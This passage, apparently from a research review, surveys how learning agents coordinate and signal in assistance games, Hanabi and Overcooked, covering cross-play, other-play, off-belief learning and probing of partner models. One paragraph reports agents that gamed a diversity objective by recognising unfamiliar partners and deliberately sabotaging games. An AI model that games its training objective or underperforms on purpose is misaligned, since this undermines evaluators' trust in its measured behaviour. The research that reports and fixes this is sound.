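For the test with people, the objects were lemons and plums, and the agents saw the grid as a colour image. Training became much less stable. One cause is that each agent's reward estimate has to include points its partner earns, though the agent doesn't know what the partner did. Woodward and colleagues therefore gave the pair a shared estimate of its total future reward, used only in training, while each agent separately estimated how much worse each action was than its best one. This method is still model-free, because it predicts only reward. With it, 64% of runs still collapsed, compared with 75% under the original method. The ten pairs in the study averaged 4.6 points with little variation, so they can't have included a collapsed run.

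Ten people unfamiliar with the research each played with one of the ten assistants. After some practice, each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 alone, in random order. They averaged 4.2 points with the assistant and 3.8 without it. The difference was statistically significant, but smaller than for trained principals, who scored 4.6 with the assistant and 3.9 alone.

Woodward and colleagues traced the shortfall to the 12% of games in which the assistant collected only the wrong fruit. In the other 88%, people and assistants averaged 4.7 points, about the same as trained pairs. The bad games must therefore have averaged only around half a point, though rounding makes this figure imprecise. The assistant usually added almost a point, but in the bad games it lost the person roughly three.

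Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinate as well with people as with trained principals once they have the right goal. This slightly overstates the result, because they removed the failures from the human games but not from the games between trained agents. It is also hard to tell whether the 12% error rate reflects the people or the assistants, since each person played with only one assistant. Participants had also read that the assistant "must learn the correct fruit from you", which encourages people to teach. The error rate might be different for users who did the task without trying to teach.

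### Which of these behaviours are signals?

All of these behaviours helped the pair share information, but they don't all involve pedagogy or pragmatics. Much of what the agents did has a simpler explanation:

| Behaviour | What it most likely is | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Principal collects a good object and the assistant collects more of the same kind | Literal | She would collect it if she were alone |
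| Principal stays still and the assistant infers the target | Undecided | She might also stay still if she were alone |
| Principal leaves nearby good objects to the assistant | Delegation | The assistant already knows the target |
| Assistant follows the principal | Information-seeking | It needs to see what she does |
| Assistant steps into the principal's view | Information-seeking, and a signal that it needs help | She responds to it |
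| Principal takes one step towards a good object and stops | Pedagogic | The step collects nothing and loses points |

Stillness is the hardest behaviour to identify as communication. When each move loses 0.4 points, a principal acting alone wouldn't walk three squares for a single object worth 1 point. If she stays still, the objects near her are probably the wrong kind, and a literal assistant could work this out. In the companion paper, a principal acting alone would also ignore a bad object. The assistants learned from stillness, but this doesn't show that the principals were using it as a signal.

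The answer in the corridor is much better evidence. A principal who was alone would either collect the object or leave it, with no reason to take one step towards it and stop. This principal did so only after the assistant appeared. But the assistant could still be interpreting the step literally, because a step towards an object suggests that it is worth having even if nobody meant to signal anything.

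A few controls would settle more of these cases. Woodward and colleagues trained some principals alone as a baseline. They could have frozen one of these principals and trained a new assistant beside it. The frozen principal would never adapt to the assistant, so the assistant could learn only how to interpret a literal principal. If a jointly trained principal made the same opening moves as the frozen one, joint training hadn't made those moves pedagogic. Opening moves are the best ones to compare, because delegation changes what the principal does later.

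Researchers could test whether a jointly trained assistant is literal or pragmatic by pairing it with a principal trained alone. A literal assistant should do about as well as before, while a pragmatic one would sometimes mistake an ordinary move for a message. The games with people were a rough version of this test, but an assistant could also misjudge people because they took unfamiliar routes.

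In tasks this small, it may also be possible to calculate what literal and pragmatic agents would do. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac build up these strategies one at a time, starting with a literal person, then adding a literal robot, a pedagogic person and a pragmatic robot. Researchers could check which of these a trained agent most resembles.

Researchers also need to check that signals have an effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes positive signalling, where an agent's messages depend on what it sees or does, from positive listening, where messages change what the receiver does. Lowe and colleagues trained pairs of agents on small games with random payoffs, in which each agent could send a message before acting. The messages predicted the sender's next action, but they did so about as well when every message was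 replaced with a random one before it reached the receiver. In the smallest games, the score for how well messages predicted actions was 0.198 with scrambled messages and 0.202 without. The correlation arose because each agent used the same network layers to choose its actions and messages, and it almost disappeared when the two had separate networks.

This problem is worse when the signals are movements, because a principal's movements nearly always depend on her goal. A better test is to change what the receiver sees and measure whether its behaviour changes. With physical signals, researchers would have to change the move the assistant sees without changing the objects. Hiding the principal from a trained assistant would be weaker evidence because, as Lowe and colleagues point out, neural networks often fail on unfamiliar inputs, even when the missing part contained nothing useful.

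### Getting started is the hard part

Later work confirms that separate learners can develop signals and shows more clearly when they fail to. In *From Grunts to Lexicons* (2025), agents learn to forage together and send messages through a separate channel. Each agent trains with its own copy of PPO, shares no weights and treats its partner as part of the environment. *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling* (2021) focuses on signals made through movement.

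Actions can carry information in two ways, and agents trained in the ordinary way tend to learn only one of them. *Learning to Communicate Through Implicit Communication Channels* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes what an action reveals about the world from what partners can infer from the choice of that action. In one of the paper's games, three agents each have a digit that only the others can see. A hint directly reveals whether one segment of an agent's digit is lit on a calculator-style display, but the choice of hint could also carry a message.

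Wang and colleagues compared standard model-free learners with agents that had a fixed code linking hints to messages. All the agents eventually guessed their digits, but the standard learners took about 12.4 steps and those with a code took 8.63. In a second game, where agents reveal squares on a grid to help each other find their goals, the agents with a code scored 2.17 times as much as the standard learners, which had the same actions available. Wang and colleagues explain that a learner can't use the meaning of a partner's choices while the partner's strategy is still unknown and changing.

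Chauhan and Bera (2026), in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth*, measured this difficulty directly. In their main task, two robot arms move a shared object, and only one of them knows which of four targets is correct. At each decision, the informed arm can send one of four symbols. Chauhan and Bera compared a sender that they had programmed to name the target with one that had to learn its own code through PPO. They trained 25 pairs of each kind:

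| Sender | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.494 |
| Learned from scratch | 0.562 |
| Learned, starting with a trained receiver | 0.857 |
| Programmed | 0.936 |

The learned sender did not do significantly better than silence. Four symbols were enough, because the programmed sender used the same four. The learner could also represent a good code, since it usually found one when its partner already understood the programmed signals. PPO could not reliably find a code when neither side had one. However, the trained receiver may not explain all of the improvement, because those pairs also started with trained arm movements and had twice as much training in total. Chauhan and Bera tried only PPO and its variants. The best alternative way of learning messages reached 0.691.

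The same methods did very well in an easier task, in which a drone sees the goal and a ground vehicle has to drive there, with the learned sender succeeding 98% of the time. In a third task, two humanoid robots carried an object by fixed handles and succeeded almost every time without messages, because each robot could feel where the other was going. Physical contact can therefore replace messages. To prevent this with the robot arms, Chauhan and Bera hid the object's position and the partner's hand from one arm and changed nothing else. Experiments like Woodward and colleagues' could use a similar control by training new assistants that see the objects but not the principal, though these assistants might still learn something from watching objects disappear.

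These results fit the order of learning in the companion paper. A principal who goes after lemons shows from the start that she wants lemons, while an arbitrary symbol means nothing until both sides use it. But signalling through movement often slows the work. *Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (2025) calculates this trade-off for a single controller whose receiver sees only how the state changes. The more information the controller sends through its actions, the more task reward it may have to give up.

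### What theory guarantees

None of these experiments guarantees that two learners will find a good strategy. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues provide the first such guarantee for an efficient method, in a repeated version of the assistance game. In each of T rounds, the principal sees a new goal and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the reward. The two learn separately. To measure their performance, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues define *assistance regret*:

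α × (total reward of the best fixed pair of strategies) − (total reward earned)

They set α to 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63, which is the most that efficient algorithms can guarantee. They prove that two separate learners can keep this regret to roughly T^(3/4) over T rounds. The average shortfall per round therefore shrinks towards zero, but halving it takes about 16 times as many rounds. In the two-button game, if the principal wants red and blue equally often, the players would eventually average at least 0.63. Guessing would get them only 0.5, so they must have learned to communicate.

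The principal's algorithm uses all the past goals to compute a good pair of strategies, one for each player, and plays the principal's. It rarely changes this plan, so that the assistant can adapt. The assistant runs a separate learner for each action the principal might take, and each learner tracks which response has earned the most reward. For example, if the principal presses left, the learner for "left" chooses what to fetch. The total regret is then at most the regret of the principal's plan, plus the assistant's losses while it adapts to each change of plan, plus a small term for the chance that the plan changes too often.

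Players learn faster if they agree in advance on a codebook that specifies which sequences of principal actions stand for which assistant strategies. The principal can then announce a new plan instead of leaving the assistant to discover it by trial and error. The regret falls to roughly √T, so halving the average shortfall takes only about four times as many rounds. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues don't know whether players can learn this fast without a codebook.

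The assistant in this theorem is model-free. It needs only a list of its own actions and the reward after each round, and never estimates the principal's goal. But the principal has to know the reward function and plan for both players, so the guarantee doesn't cover two networks that both learn by trial and error. It also covers only rounds with one action each. The assistant receives a reward every round, whereas Woodward and colleagues' assistants had to work out what a person wanted without seeing the reward.

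The guarantee also assumes that the goals don't depend on what the players do. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give a counterexample in which an opponent picks each goal after studying the earlier rounds. There are three goals, and the principal has two signals, which affect the reward only through what they tell the assistant. The opponent can always pick a goal that the players will get right at most half the time. The best fixed pair of strategies would have been right at least two thirds of the time, so the players average at least a sixth of a point less per round than that pair, however long they learn. Real users aren't opponents, but what they want next often depends on what the assistant has just done, and the guarantee doesn't cover that case.

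## Private codes and conventions that others do not share

Two agents that train together can communicate perfectly with each other and fail with everyone else. Their shared reward depends on whether they understand each other, so they have no reason to choose signals that a third party would understand.

### Perfect with a partner, guessing with a stranger

The two-button game has two perfect codes. Suppose half of all training runs settle on one and half on the other. Every trained pair then scores 1. Now take the principal from one run and the assistant from another. Half the time their codes match and they score 1, and half the time the codes are opposite and they score 0. The average is

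½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

which is no better than guessing. A larger vocabulary makes this worse. With n equally likely goals and n free signals, two codes chosen at random agree on one goal on average, so strangers earn 1/n.

*Cross-play* tests an agent with partners from other training runs, while *self-play* tests it with its own training partner. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) calculates both scores from a square table that pairs every run with itself and with every other run. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, and the cross-play score is the average of the remaining cells. A large gap between the two scores means that the agents depend on conventions from their own training.

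Real learning algorithms produce this gap. *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability* (2023) describes 30 training runs on a tiny card game in which one player has to signal her hand through her actions. The runs settled on different conventions, and players with different conventions failed to coordinate.

That game is a miniature of Hanabi, the standard test for this problem. In Hanabi, players see their partner's cards but not their own. They must play the cards of each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum score of 25, and three wrong plays end the game. A player can spend a turn and a token on a hint, which points out every card of one colour or one rank in the partner's hand. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 23.97 points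 with their own partners and 2.52 with each other. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took this as "play your second card".

The fruit-collecting agents had a milder version of the problem, since each pair had its own habitual first step.

### Teaching a student that has already learned

*Interpretable and Pedagogical Examples* (Milli, Abbeel and Mordatch, 2017) compares two ways of training a teacher network and a student network. The teacher knows a concept and picks examples of it, and the student has to infer the concept from them. The teacher therefore plays the role of the principal, and the student that of the assistant.

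In joint training, the teacher and student networks adjust together to reduce the student's errors. The teacher can then use a picture of a giraffe to mean "dog", as long as the student learns to decode it. In the alternative approach, Milli and colleagues first train the student on random examples of each concept, then freeze it and train the teacher to choose the best examples for it.

They tried this with four types of concept and compared the teacher's examples with the ones a sensible person might choose:

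| Concept | Sensible pair of examples | Teacher trained second | Random examples | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rectangle | Opposite corners | Closest to the corners | Further away | Further away |
| A distribution with two peaks | One example at each peak | Closest to the peaks | Further away | Further away |
| A combination of features, such as "red" | Two objects with only those features in common | 87% match | 36% match | 0% match |
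| A category in a hierarchy, such as "ape" | Two members with no smaller category in common | 100% match | Better than joint training | At most 20% match |

Joint training worked for the networks. In the rectangle task, the jointly trained student also found the right rectangle after two examples, but those points had no clear relation to the rectangle.

The rectangle task also shows why the order of training matters. A student trained first on random points inside rectangles learns to guess only rectangles that contain all the points it has seen. A point outside the rectangle would make this student guess wrongly, so the teacher learns to choose points inside it, and the corners are the most informative of these. This matches the first round of RSA, in which a speaker adapts to a literal listener.

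Further rounds of alternating training didn't make the examples more readable. Milli and colleagues also tried training the student on random examples and then training both networks jointly, but the resulting code was no more readable than with joint training from the start. Training the student on random examples first therefore seems to help only if the student then stays fixed while the teacher learns.

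The tests with people were less impressive. In the first, 60 people saw two example lines for each concept and then judged which of five other lines belonged to it. Those who saw the teacher's examples judged all five lines correctly for 18% of the concepts, compared with 8% for those who saw random examples. The best person in the teacher's group reached 70%, and the best in the other group 20%. In the second test, 80 people classified images by their features. Accuracy was 76% with the teacher's examples and 71% with random ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Neither test included the jointly trained teacher's examples, so they show only that the readable teacher beat random selection.

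Part of the shortfall arose because the student network was an imperfect model of human learners. Many people seemed to assume that each set of lines had one peak, so they accepted lines halfway between the two examples. People also gave colour too much weight. The teacher had adapted to a student without these tendencies. An assistant trained with a frozen principal would have a similar weakness, because its performance would be limited by how closely that principal resembled real users.

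### Adding pragmatics to a code

Pragmatic reasoning lets a pair of agents convey more with the code they have. Two studies show this in referential games, where a teacher sends a message to help a student pick the right object from several. In both studies, the agents have a model of their partner.

Yuan, Fu and colleagues (2020) use reinforcement learning in *Emergence of Pragmatics from Referential Game between Theory of Mind Agents*, but part of the teacher's network predicts what the student will believe after each possible message. During training, the student reports its actual beliefs so that the teacher can correct these predictions. The student updates its beliefs using a built-in version of Bayes' rule, but it has to learn what the messages mean. Training alternates between the two agents.

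Suppose the objects are a blue sphere, a red sphere and a blue cone. In the first phase of training, the teacher learns to name a unique feature whenever the target has one, so it says "cone" for the cone. In the next phase, the student learns that a teacher who says "blue" probably doesn't mean the cone, so it takes "blue" to mean the blue sphere. With seven candidates, each a set of abstract symbols, the pair succeeded 93.2% of the time. Two earlier methods without this mutual modelling reached 80.8% and 64.2%.

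Yuan and colleagues also tested whether words keep the meanings people give them, by teaching the agents a human-readable vocabulary and then letting them adapt to each other. With four candidates, 98.8% of the teacher's messages still named a real feature of the target, compared with 74.5% for one of the earlier methods, although the two methods were almost equally accurate. They credit the alternating training, in which one agent learns while the other is frozen, so the learner has to keep whatever already works with its partner.

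Kang, Wang and de Melo (2020), in *Incorporating Pragmatic Reasoning Communication into Emergent Language*, add pragmatic reasoning only after training. Their agents first use ordinary model-free learning to develop a code for picking one of two objects. The code mostly describes colour, so when both objects have similar colours, the agents succeed only 53% of the time. Kang and colleagues then freeze the networks and give each agent a copy of its partner's, so it can predict how the partner would respond.

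If only the speaker reasons in this way, success rises to at most 55.6%. If both sides reason, each repeatedly picking the best reply to the other's strategy, it rises to 80.6%. A method that lists the possible pairs of strategies and selects among the equilibria reaches 94%. These figures require a perfect copy of the partner. When each agent learned its model of the partner by imitation, the model's outputs were about 97% similar to the real ones, but the 80.6% and 94% scores fell to 68.6% and 69.9%. A small error in the partner model removed roughly half of the gain. The code is also still private, so a stranger would have to learn it before this reasoning could help.

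### Other-play

Hu and colleagues proposed other-play in 2020 to prevent agents from relying on arbitrary choices. They illustrate it with a game in which two players each pull one of ten levers and earn a reward only if they pick the same one. Nine of the levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two agents that train together will settle on one of the nine and score 1. If one of them then plays with a stranger trained the same way, they will match one time in nine and average 0.11. Two strangers do much better to pull the lever that pays 0.9, because it is the only one that stands out.

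Training with other-play has three steps:

1. The designer lists the relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the ways of swapping the colours.
2. At the start of each episode, the training program draws a random relabelling for each agent and applies it to everything that agent sees and does.
3. The agents then learn from shared reward as usual.

Each agent's policy therefore has to work with a partner who might have made the arbitrary choices differently. In symbols, training looks for the policy π that maximises

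E_φ [ J(π¹, φ(π²)) ]

where J is the expected reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a random relabelling.

Other-play can't solve the two-button game. The buttons are interchangeable, so under random relabelling every code averages 0.5, which is the true score with a stranger. Other-play can help only if something in the game distinguishes the options. For example, if there is a single button, pressing it loses points, and one goal is rarer than the other, then "press for the rare goal" is the one best code.

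In Hanabi, other-play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. Training agents to also predict whether each card was playable raised it to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it. Hu and colleagues then recruited 20 members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but weren't experts. With an other-play agent, they averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45% of games. With a self-play agent, they averaged 9.15 points and lost all their lives in 85% of games.

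Some private conventions survive other-play, because it blocks only those that treat interchangeable things differently. For example, one agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention treats all colours alike, so relabelling them doesn't affect it, but no newcomer would guess what the hint means.

Other-play assumes that the partner has reasoned the same way about the same list of symmetries. This is reasonable for two companies that agree on an algorithm. Wolski and colleagues trained other-play agents with 11 versions of the code in Yokai, another cooperative card game, and found that pairs from different versions scored 4.85 on average, against 4.89 for pairs from the same version. They had discarded another 11 versions that played badly even with their own partners. But a person hasn't agreed to any algorithm. If the two buttons were coloured red and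 blue, most people would press red for the red object, but other-play deliberately ignores such labels.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) addresses the conventions that other-play misses by controlling how much an agent may infer from its partner's choices. Training starts with a fixed policy π₀, usually one that acts at random. The agent interprets every past move as if π₀ had made it, but expects everyone to play well from then on. If its partner hints that a card is green, the agent learns that the card is green. It infers nothing from the partner's decision to give that hint, because a random player would have had no reason for it.

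In practice, a separate network first learns to guess the hidden cards on the assumption that all past moves came from π₀. At each step of training, the program draws a possible hand from these guesses, simulates the next few moves from there and updates the agent with the simulated reward. The resulting policy is

π₁(a | h) ∝ exp( Q(a | h) / T )

where h is what the agent has seen so far, Q is the expected reward under those two assumptions, and T sets how much randomness remains. Hu and colleagues prove that for a given π₀ and T there is exactly one such policy, as long as the players take turns. Two laboratories that never speak to each other should therefore end up with the same agent.

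In a small game, Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess scores 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or she can give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob can see the pet. She can also end the game and take 1 point. Self-play agents use the light. Across ten runs, about half of the pairings scored 10 and the rest scored −10, for an average near 0, so with a stranger Alice would do better to end the game. Off-belief agents remove the barrier and always score 5 with any partner, which is less than the 10 that partners can score when they share a light code.

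The process can be repeated. A level 2 agent interprets past moves as if a level 1 agent had made them, a level 3 agent does the same with level 2, and so on. Each level adds one round of pragmatic reasoning, much as RSA does. Hu and colleagues compared these levels with other methods in two-player Hanabi. The last column gives scores with a bot trained to imitate people on an online games site:

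| Method | Own partner | Partner from another run | Imitation of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

An agent with no conventions can therefore score almost 21 out of 25. Conventions add about three points with a partner who shares them, and off-belief learning recovers most of those points without making the agent incompatible with strangers. But as the last column shows, the level 4 agent still lost about seven points when it played with the agent that imitates people instead of another agent of its own kind.

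Off-belief learning assumes that the user begins from the same π₀ and reasons to about the same depth. The choice of π₀ would matter even more in an assistance game. A user who moves at random is as likely to walk towards a lemon when she wants plums as when she wants lemons. An assistant that began with a random π₀ would therefore learn nothing about the goal from her movements, and further levels would have little information to use. The designer would have to start with an explicit user model in which the user at least pursues her own goal.

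Other methods also achieve high cross-play scores. Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, train a sequence of agents, each learning to respond to the one below it. Training all the levels at once gave competitive results without a list of symmetries. *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) reports that plain self-play can be enough if the network receives the game in a suitable representation. Its agents did about as well with partners from other training runs as with their own.

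### Practising with many partners

A designer can also train one agent with a population of partners, so that no single convention works with all of them. Much of this research uses Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen, load onions into pots and serve soup. The conventions in this game are mostly about who does which task and who gives way.

*Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (Loo, Trivedi and Meghjani, 2025) describes several ways to build a population of agents. The simplest collects agents from separate self-play runs and adds earlier, less skilled versions of each. Another rewards the population for varied behaviour. A third trains each new partner to score well with itself and badly with the existing partners, so it has to find a new convention.

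Agents can cheat under that last method by learning to recognise unfamiliar partners and deliberately playing badly with them, which lowers the cross-play score without producing a new convention. In a simple meeting task, agents trained with the basic method did this in 59% of cross-play episodes by leaving the area, which ended the episode. Loo and colleagues reduced this to about 1% by also training each agent to play well with its own partner, starting from situations that had arisen with unfamiliar ones. After this training, an agent can't treat those situations as a cue to sabotage the game.

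How well an agent works with new partners depends on the population it trained with. Loo and colleagues trained agents on three kinds of population and tested them with new partners of each kind. With new partners of Loo and colleagues' own kind, an agent trained on that kind served 6.6 dishes on average, while agents trained on the other two populations served 4.9 and 3.8. Training with a population therefore relies on the user resembling someone in it.

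*PopGen* (2026) tests cooking agents with partners that skip part of the task. One partner served soup but never fetched an onion. A self-play agent put no onions in the pot either, so the pair made no soup, whereas an agent trained on *PopGen*'s more varied population added about five onions per episode. Another partner filled the pot but never started it cooking. With this partner, the self-play agent picked up a dish about 22 times per episode but never got any soup to put in it. The population-trained agent adapted only slightly, serving 0.7 soups per episode.

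Recent results with people are better. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with agents that had trained beside a range of imperfect partners. They scored higher and collided less often with these agents than with agents trained by other methods. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) varies the kitchens as well as the partners. Its agents outperformed earlier ones with strangers, imitations of people and real people. These kitchens mainly test whether an agent can divide up work and keep out of the way, and it could do both well without being able to interpret a deliberate signal.

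### Starting from what people do

The most direct remedy is to train or test the agent with data from people. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built stand-ins for human Hanabi players from a large collection of games. They keep the stand-ins on their own servers, so other researchers can test agents against them but can't freely train with them. They also released 3,079 of the human games, deliberately few, to encourage methods that need little data. An agent developed with such data treats its user as someone who plays like the people in the records, but she may be less experienced or follow different conventions.

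A designer can also supply human conventions directly. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), language models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, write complete Hanabi policies as programs, with and without a written set of players' conventions. A designer can read these programs to see how they interpret a hint, which is much harder with a trained network.

In *The Convention Gap*, Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) used recorded Hanabi games to measure how much people depend on conventions. For every card played, they calculated the chance that it would fail, given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards. For pairs of people, this chance averaged 31.4%, but only 5.3% of the cards they played failed. The players had evidently inferred more from their partners' choices than the literal content of the hints. They came from a site whose community publishes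 its conventions, so casual players probably depend on conventions less.

Fukushima and colleagues also examined an older study in which people played with one of three hand-written AI partners, assigned at random for each game. People took similar risks with all three, playing cards that had about a 40% chance of failing based on literal information alone. These plays failed 34.4% of the time with a partner that chose its hints without considering what the person would infer, and 14.4% of the time with one that reasoned about intentions when giving and receiving hints. The same people also did better with the partner that reasoned about intentions, so the difference wasn't only due to which people played with which partner.

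The clearest sign of trouble came when people played cards that no hint had pointed to. With a human partner, these plays failed 22.3% of the time, although the literal information implied a failure rate of 68.5%. With AI partners, they failed 84.3% of the time, compared with an implied rate of 72.2%. These were different groups of players and such plays were rare, but one likely explanation is that people were reading messages into the AI's moves that it had not sent.

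## What a model-free agent knows about its partner, and what that leaves unsaid

Cross-play shows whether an agent can work with partners it hasn't trained with, but not what it has learned about them. An agent that adapts well may have worked out how skilled its partner is, or it may follow a simple rule that happens to suit most partners. Researchers have examined the memories of trained agents to find out which.

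### Fast and slow cooks

*Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) tested whether a model-free agent would learn to represent its partner's abilities if it trained with many different partners. The agent and its partner played Overcooked, with the work split into two jobs, filling the pot and serving the soup. For each job, a partner waited a fixed number of time steps between actions (1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 in training), so it might fill the pot quickly but serve slowly. The agent couldn't see these delays, but it had an extra action that set its partner's job, and the partner always complied.

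The agent trained with PPO and earned reward for delivering soup, plus some early reward for the steps towards it. Its recurrent network had a general-purpose memory, and its training included no separate task of predicting the partner.

Mon-Williams and colleagues then tested the agent in five small kitchens with new partners, whose delays were 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps. It earned more than both an agent without memory and an agent with memory that had trained with a single partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they were faster at. For each kitchen, the researchers kept the best of five training runs, so the results show what this training can achieve rather than its typical outcome.

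The study examined the agent's memory with *linear probes*. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from a weighted sum of the numbers in a network's memory. Here, the property was the partner's speed at one of the jobs. At the start of a game, the probes did no better than ones trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose as the game went on, and rose most for the agent that had trained with varied partners.

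Another control agent had varied partners but couldn't set their jobs. Probes recovered much less from its memory, even less than from the memory of the agent trained with one partner. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that agents learn to model their partners when they can act on the information. When the researchers made the agent faster, it settled on a policy that didn't depend on the partner at all, presumably because it could do most of the work itself.

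They also trained an agent with partners that sometimes changed speed during a game. In the test, a partner started out fast at filling the pot and slow at serving, then swapped these speeds halfway through. Soup production recovered after the swap, and the partner went from mostly filling the pot to mostly serving. The agent's memory also moved towards the states it normally reached with partners of the new kind.

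The last experiment removed the agent's view of the kitchen. The "blind" agents received only their own position, the direction they faced and what they were holding. Their partners prepared ingredients, and how often they acted at random ranged from never to always. Blind agents trained with varied partners delivered 9.43 soups per game on average, compared with 5.8 for blind agents trained with one partner and 1.08 for those without memory.

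Mon-Williams and colleagues take this as evidence that blind agents model their partners too, but they report only the blind agents' soup counts, which a simpler strategy could explain. For example, an agent could keep returning to the pot and fetch onions itself whenever it failed to pick up any soup. This strategy requires memory, and an agent would probably learn it only if some of its training partners were unreliable, but the agent wouldn't need to estimate how reliable its current partner is.

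This isn't quite an assistance game either, because both cooks are making soup and the hidden fact is the partner's skill, not its goal. The partner also never chooses an action to inform the agent. The study is therefore evidence about whether model-free agents learn about their partners, but not about whether they learn to interpret deliberate signals.

### What probes leave open

The probes became more accurate over time in all three conditions, including the one with a single training partner. That agent did not need to tell partners apart during training, but its memory still contained information about their speeds, probably because speed affects everything else in the kitchen. A fast partner fills the pot sooner, and any record of recent events will reflect this.

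Researchers have found the same problem in language models. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares models trained on ordinary data with models trained on data where a linguistic feature, such as tense, did not help with the task. Probes for the feature performed about equally well on both. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, warns that a network can carry information from earlier processing that its later steps never use.

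Even an untrained network can store a good deal about its inputs. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared the memories of recurrent networks with the records an ideal statistician would keep. Untrained networks often matched these records about as well as trained ones, probably because a random recurrent network keeps a scrambled history of its inputs. Random numbers are therefore too weak a baseline for the Overcooked probes. The agent trained with one partner is a better baseline, and the difference between its scores and those of the agent trained with varied partners is the best evidence that training added something.

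Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe score with two reference points. The floor is the score that someone could achieve from simple inputs alone, and the ceiling is the best score possible from everything the network received. The useful quantity is then

(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

In one of Garg's experiments, a small network had to combine the results of several studies. After a change in the data, the network recovered 82% of the available range between floor and ceiling, up from 78%, even though its probe score fell from 0.64 to 0.40. The ceiling had fallen from 0.82 to 0.47 and the floor had risen from 0.01 to 0.09, so the lower score isn't evidence that the network had lost track of what it needed. Garg also re-examined four influential probing studies of language models, including one on whether models represent their users' demographics.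 Some of the studies' claims held up against a floor computed from the input text alone, but the text largely explained others.

The same correction could alter the Overcooked comparison. The agent that couldn't set its partner's job had a partner that switched from one job to another during the game. Before the switch, the agent had no way to learn how fast its partner was at the second job. This lowered the highest probe score it could reach in that part of the game, so its low score may partly reflect a lack of evidence rather than a lack of pressure to learn.

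To show that an agent uses information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the agent's behaviour changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by removing a property from a network's internal state and measuring the effect on its main task. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, instead added information to a model-free agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. Their probes of the agent's internal state predicted where it would later push each box far better than probes that received only the board. By altering these internal plans, they could steer the agent into carrying out different ones. This is strong evidence that a model-free agent can learn to plan, although the plans concern boxes and not another agent.

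An agent can also hold information about another player and make little use of it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested language models in repeated two-choice games against opponents with fixed strategies. Probes estimated each opponent's strategy from the model's internal state. In about 95% of games, the best reply to that estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Shifting the internal state towards a different opponent strategy moved the model's choices in the expected direction about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

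Mon-Williams and colleagues made no such intervention, but they suggest copying an agent's memory from one game into another to see whether it adapts faster to a partner it has met before. Copying in the memory of the wrong partner would be more revealing. If the agent relies on a stored estimate of its partner's speeds, it should start by giving the new partner the old partner's job. The researchers would then have to let the game continue because, as *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a changed action alters everything later decisions depend on, so measuring only the next move can miss the main effect.

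For now, the Overcooked agents' behaviour is better evidence than the probes that they use information about their partner. Agents with memory outperformed those without, and they assigned jobs to suit the partner. But they might not have used an estimate of the partner's speed. A simple rule such as "keep the partner on this job while soup is coming out, and otherwise try the other one" would produce much of the same behaviour, including the recovery after a swap.

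### What a capable agent must contain

Some theorists ask what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, whatever its training method. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove such a result for agents that receive a goal as an input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. They assume that, for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the agent can see the whole state.

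Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can work out how the environment behaves. If an action leads to a certain next state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For example, if P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect at goals of 51 steps, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. If the agent succeeds only half as often as a perfect one, the same guarantee requires goals of 101 steps.

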